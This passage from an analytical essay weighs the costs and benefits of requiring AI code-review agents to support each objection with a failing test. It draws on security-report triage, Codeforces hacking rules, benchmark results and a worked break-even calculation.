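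By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports with suggested fixes were much more efficient to handle. At the old rate, reading 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours, and reading 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000. The filtering therefore saved the maintainers a great deal of work even if each report took as long to read as before.

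A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck is now fixing vulnerabilities, which depends on maintainers' limited time, rather than finding them. This may explain why 44 of the reported vulnerabilities had no fix by mid-November. The number of fixes is therefore a poor measure of how many reports were correct. It also doesn't measure how many real bugs were among the thousands of findings that were never reported.

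GitHub's Security Lab follows a similar approach in its other work. A person checks every report, includes a proof of concept, answers the maintainers' questions and helps test the fix. Stöckli believes this combination contributes to the lab's 95% fix rate. The rate can't be credited to the proof of concept alone.

This kind of manual checking is hard to scale. In October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from Glasswing. It called human validation its bottleneck. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. A team that relies on people to approve its reviewer agent's tests could face the same bottleneck.

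### Programming contests

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, has a version of the evidence rule that works with very little dispute. Contestants write programs that must give the right answer for every permitted input. In a standard round, a contestant whose program has passed the preliminary tests can lock it, giving up the chance to change it, and then read some rivals' programs. If one looks wrong, the contestant can attempt a *hack* by submitting an input to try to make it fail.

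The site first checks that the input obeys the limits in the problem statement. It then runs the rival's program on it and compares the output with that of the problem-setters' reference solution. The challenger gains 100 points if the rival's program gives a wrong answer, crashes or takes too long, and loses 50 if it gives the right answer.

Suppose that `last_page` were a contest problem. Reviewer B, who believes that an empty list should have one page, would submit the input `(0, 5)`. The reference solution and the challenged program would both return 0, so reviewer B would lose 50 points. The challenger supplies only an input, not the expected answer, so a mistaken belief about that answer can't make correct code fail.

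The other difficulties QEMU and GitHub faced also mostly disappear. The problem statement specifies which inputs are permitted, so nobody has to ask whether a real user could produce them. One wrong answer is enough to reject a solution, so nobody has to judge how serious the failure is. Ordinary software rarely has a complete specification of its permitted inputs. It also rarely has a trusted program that already does the same job, since such a program would often make the new one unnecessary.

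A team can still use the contest format when a change is supposed to make a function faster or tidier without altering its results, because the parent version can serve as the reference solution. The reviewer agent only has to submit an input that the function's documentation allows, and the system can compare the two versions' results. The same approach works when a team translates a program into another programming language.

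#### Penalties for failed objections

The scoring discourages guesses. If a contestant has a chance *q* of being right, the average gain from a hack is 100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) points. This is positive only when *q* is greater than one third, so a contestant who wants to maximise points should not act on weaker suspicions. In general, if a successful objection earns *G* points and a failed one loses *L*, objecting gains points on average only when *q* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). Making the penalty equal to the reward would raise the threshold to one half.

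GitHub's reputation score and its limit on new reporters' submissions have a similar purpose, but a reporter with a poor score may be able to open another account. A team of agents controls which reviewers take part, so it can keep an accurate record. But points alone won't necessarily influence a reviewer agent. The team would have to use them in training, as Deng and colleagues did with their rewards for counterexamples, or allow an agent with a poor record fewer objections.

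A penalty also suppresses some correct objections. If a reviewer has ten suspicions, each with a 30% chance of being right, about three are real bugs, but under the Codeforces scoring it should raise none. This does little harm in a contest, because the site runs a larger set of tests on the surviving programs after the round and catches many of the remaining mistakes. Code review may have no later round of testing. A team that wants to hear about uncertain but dangerous bugs could penalise only the objections that a reviewer presents as proven.

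## What the rule costs the reviewer

A reviewer agent that only has to describe a bug in prose can stop once it has read the code. Under an evidence rule, it also has to do the following:

1. Build the project and its dependencies, so that tests can run.
2. Work out how to reach the suspect code, including which functions to call and what state the program must be in.
3. Write the test and find a source for the expected result.
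4. Run the test and read the output.
5. If the test doesn't fail as expected, decide whether the test or the objection is wrong, and perhaps try again.

Most of the money goes on writing and rewriting the test. In *Echo* (2026), a system that writes tests from bug reports, this stage accounted for 72% of the cost, and finding the relevant code accounted for the rest. Echo's most expensive case used 21.4 million *tokens* (the word fragments that language model providers charge for) and ended without a test.

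A reviewer needs to build the project only once, because one working environment serves every later objection, but that build can take a lot of work. *RepoClean* (2026) allows an agent up to two hours and 150 steps to set up a project's tests. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) limited its benchmark to 200 projects because confirming each environment took several attempts by a top coding agent. Automated builds also sometimes fail. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports success for 79.6% of projects. In the remaining fifth, a reviewer under a hard rule could not support any objection until somebody fixed the build.

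A team can spread the cost of setting up a test environment by storing the setup instructions for later agents, as *BootstrapAgent* (2026) does. If setup cost $20, it would add 10 cents per objection across 200 objections, but $5 per objection across four. If the author agent already runs the project's tests, the reviewer can use a copy of its environment.

The cost per objection includes attempts that end without a test. An outsider who fails to prove a bug to GitHub loses their own time. In a team of agents, the same owner pays for the reviewer and the author, so the owner still pays when the burden of proof moves to the reviewer. Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) had agents write code to reproduce tables from research papers. The median run that ended in an error cost $0.78 and took 70 minutes, compared with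 $0.32 and 20 minutes for a full success. The task is different, but a reviewer with a false objection may similarly keep looking for a failure that doesn't exist until its budget runs out.

### What a review costs without the rule

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) provides a baseline with a benchmark of 1,000 changes from 98 GitHub projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the merge, while people reported the other half later and the researchers traced them back to the changes. The researchers checked a sample of 40 bugs and judged 37 to be real and detectable.

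The agents saw the project, the change and its description, but nobody told them there was a bug. Each agent wrote a list of findings, ranked by severity, and three judge models voted on whether a finding matched the known bug. The table shows results for four of the ten models, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark.

| Model | Known bug in top five findings | Findings per review | Input tokens | Price | Minutes |
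|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | 6.3 | 2.9 million | $2.97 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 2.8 | 1.4 million | $1.76 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3% | 3.1 | 1.3 million | $1.77 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 3.1 | 2.8 million | $0.62 | 3.7 |

These rates don't hold for every project. On another 800 tasks from a large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a different benchmark, reports that its strongest agent found only about a third of the known defects. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the other findings were false, so their results don't show how much an evidence rule would have filtered out.

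The agents spent 75% of their turns (steps in the agent's loop) reading and searching, and only 8% running code, which includes builds and short scripts as well as tests. These percentages are shares of turns, not of reviews. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns, and half of its reviews lasted at least 35 turns, so a typical review might include three or four turns that run code. A typical GPT-5.6 Sol review might include about one.

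Running code helped Opus 5 find a few bugs that other models missed. To check a change to how yt-dlp, a video downloader, reads livestream pages, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the code on some of them, and reported that the code found video IDs on only two of the nine pages tested. For GitExtensions, a graphical Git program, it installed Microsoft's .NET development kit and wrote a small build script to prove that a library file was missing from the finished program. Many teams don't give their reviewers the web access and installation rights that these checks needed.

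An evidence rule would make running the code routine, but only after the reviewer becomes suspicious. In Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because of claims in a code comment and the change's description that it worked. No reviewer objected, so the rule would not have led anyone to run the code.

### Tests that authors write for themselves

Author agents already write many tests, apparently with little effect on their success. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on the 500 real GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the issues and created test files for 84%, while GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and created test files for only 2.4%.

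The researchers then told two models to write at least one new test file per issue, and two others to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

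None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant, but the tests may still have been useful. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 better. The experiment measured only the value of new test files, because the agents could still run the project's existing tests and try things out on the command line.

A reviewer's failing test serves a different purpose from the tests an author agent writes for its own code. Across five models, the author agents' test files contained about 44,000 statements that printed a value and fewer than 9,000 that checked one. Printing a value helps an agent understand the program, but it can't settle an objection because it doesn't produce a pass or a failure. An author's test may also repeat the mistake in its code, and will then pass. A reviewer may read the issue differently, and its test counts only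 if the code fails it.

No author in this experiment faced a false objection, so a test had nothing to filter out. The result is more useful as a measure of the extra work involved. Asking GPT-5.2 for a test file raised its average input from about 243,000 tokens per issue to about 265,000. An agent already working on the code can write some kind of test with little extra effort, but producing one that fails for the right reason takes far more work.

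### The price of one objection

Nobody has published the cost of testing a reviewer agent's objections, but several studies report costs for similar work. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports the lowest, 9 cents per bug report, for a test generator called Otter using the old model GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues put ReproAgent at 14 cents, and list older methods at $1.80 and $2.75. ANYPoC costs $2.61 or $5.02 per report, depending on the model, but that includes checking the facts and repeating the run. *ReproBench* (2026), in which agents reproduce known security flaws from scratch, reports an average of 89 cents and 3.2 million tokens per run.

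The earlier figure of at most 81 cents per run for WitnessGym, the benchmark of planted bugs, is the whole $8,700 budget divided by the 10,800 runs of the main comparison. But Qi and colleagues also analysed subsets of 500 and 400 bugs with the same six agents and two settings. If they ran all of those separately, the total doubles to 21,600 runs and the cost falls to 40 cents per run. About 45% of the runs in the main comparison succeeded, so each working test cost roughly $0.90 to $1.80. These figures average over cheap and expensive models, so the best agent probably cost more per run.

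| Work | Price per attempt |
|---|---|
| Otter: test from a bug report | $0.09 |
| ReProAgent: test from a bug report | $0.14 |
| WitnessGym: test for a planted bug | $0.40–$0.81 (arithmetic) |
| *ReproBench*: reproduction of a known security flaw | $0.89 |
| ANYPoC: fact-check, proof and repeated run | $2.61–$5.02 |

An estimate of $1 per objection therefore seems reasonable for a capable model with a working environment. Testing all 6.3 findings in an average Opus 5 review would raise the review's price from about $3 to about $9. At ReProAgent's price the review would cost less than $4, and at ANYPoC's higher price about $34. For comparison, Anthropic sells a review service in which several agents examine each change and, according to its documentation, a step checks their findings against the code's actual behaviour. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to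 check AI-generated content*, a typical review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes.

The delay could be harder to accept than the price. *ReproBench* recorded 88.9 hours for 369 runs, or about 14 minutes each. At that rate, running six tests in a row would add nearly an hour and a half to a ten-minute review. Running them in parallel would cut the delay to the length of the slowest test.

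The cost per useful test depends on how often the reviewer is right. In the earlier filter example, 100 objections from the poor reviewer yielded 18 that were correct and had accepted tests. At $1 per attempt, each of those 18 cost $5.56. The good reviewer's 100 objections yielded 50, at $2 each.

### When the rule pays

A hard rule is worthwhile when the harm it prevents from false objections is greater than the harm from the real defects it loses plus the cost of testing. Let *p*, *s* and *f* have the same meanings as in the filter formula: the share of objections that are right, the chance that a right objection gets an accepted test, and the chance that a wrong one does. Let *H* be the average harm when an author acts on a false objection, *D* the harm from a real defect that nobody fixes, and *c* the cost of testing an objection. For each objection, the rule removes a false one with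 probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) and loses a right one with probability *p*(1 − *s*). It pays when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*H* > *p*(1 − *s*)*D* + *c*

Take the poor reviewer, with *p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, and suppose that a test costs $1 and an unfixed defect costs $200. Suppose also that acting on a false objection wastes $2 of the author agent's work and has a 10% chance of introducing a new $200 defect, so *H* is $22. The assumed 10% is near the low end of the 9% to 21% that Bui measured for mistaken complaints about finished patches. Finally, suppose that without the rule, the author agent fixes every real defect the reviewer reports.

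For 100 objections, the rule removes 63 false ones, which saves $1,386. It also removes 12 that identify real defects, which costs $2,400, and the tests cost another $100. The team is $1,114 worse off, even though 70% of the objections were false.

The next table shows how likely a false objection must be to damage the code for the rule to break even, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even chance of damage |
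|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Tests are free | 18% |
| Tests cost $5 each | 22% |
| *s* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 9% |
| *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.84 | The rule never pays |

The price of testing hardly matters here. Raising *s* to 0.8 reverses the answer in the rule's favor, because the rule then loses 6 real defects instead of 12 and the assumed 10% chance of damage is just above the new threshold. With the good reviewer, there are too few false objections to make up for the lost defects, even if every one damaged the code. The price of testing matters more when defects cost little. In a throwaway script where an unfixed defect costs $5, the lost defects cost 60 cents per objection, less than the dollar spent on the test.

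The rule prevents less harm if the system already rejects any edit that breaks a previously passing test, because false objections then do less damage. The rule also makes the team miss some real defects, and this safeguard doesn't catch most of them because the existing tests don't detect them.

A graded rule can do better in the same case. It sends a person the 75 rejected objections, of which 12 are right and 63 are wrong. Meta's engineers needed a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so suppose each objection takes five minutes to read and costs $5. Reading all 75 then costs $375. If the person recognises all 12 real defects and approves no false objections, the team comes out $911 ahead. It still comes out ahead if the person recognises only eight. But reading all 100 objections without tests would cost $500, only $25 more than the tests and the 75 readings together. At these prices,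 testing is worthwhile mainly if few people are available to read objections or if test results make objections quicker to judge.

### Objections the reviewer never raises

The break-even condition counts only objections the reviewer makes. A reviewer that must prove every objection may not report a bug that would take a lot of work to test, and a list of rejected objections would not include that bug. It might also use its limited resources on six small bugs instead of one serious one.

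Requiring a failing test could lead reviewers to hold back real bugs. No experiment has measured this effect, but Yang and colleagues found that reviewers do hold back real bugs under some instructions. Their standard prompt encouraged agents to report only important findings. When they asked instead for a comprehensive list ranked by severity, Claude Opus 4.8 put the known bug in its top five in 64% of reviews, up from 58%, and the price rose by 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about five percentage points, while Opus 5 did not improve.

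A team can reduce this risk by asking for the full list of objections before any testing begins, then giving the testing to a separate agent. The reviewer then has no reason to avoid difficult bugs, and the team can see which objections have not been tested. But a longer list takes more work to test, and the comprehensive prompt raised Opus 4.8's findings from 2.8 to 4.7 per review.

One way to spend less on tests is to require them only for objections that the author agent disputes. But author agents accept false objections too easily. Bui's models edited their code after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. If an author agent gave in equally often to the poor reviewer's 70 false objections, it would act on 39 to 56 of them without a test, so the rule would no longer filter out most of them.

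Testing only the most severe objections is safer if the others remain as advice. In the October benchmark, 89% of the known bugs that agents found were among their top three findings. Testing three findings instead of six would roughly halve the testing bill for Opus 5. The team still has to decide what to do with a severe objection that is difficult to test, such as a suspected route for running an attacker's code, and dropping it to save a few dollars would be hard to justify.

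A quick fact-check can also remove many false objections before anyone pays for a test, as ANYPoC's analyser did. A strict limit on attempts, however, can cost more than it saves. Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping early, since 90% of ReProAgent's successes needed no more than five rounds. But if a five-round limit lost a tenth of the tests for real defects, *s* would fall from 0.6 to 0.54. In the worked case, this would cost another $360 per 100 objections, more than the entire testing bill. When defects are expensive, spending more to raise *s* makes more sense, as long as the extra attempts don't let many more false objections through.

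Developers can also make the code easier to test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a retry loop, which waits after a failure and then tries again. If the program reads the time from a replaceable clock, a test can move a fake clock forward through the failure and recovery without waiting. Developers do this work once, and every later reviewer can use it. The same source warns that a test anyone can run with one command may still burden the organisation. For example, somebody may have to approve access to the data it needs, and that delay won't appear in the token bill.
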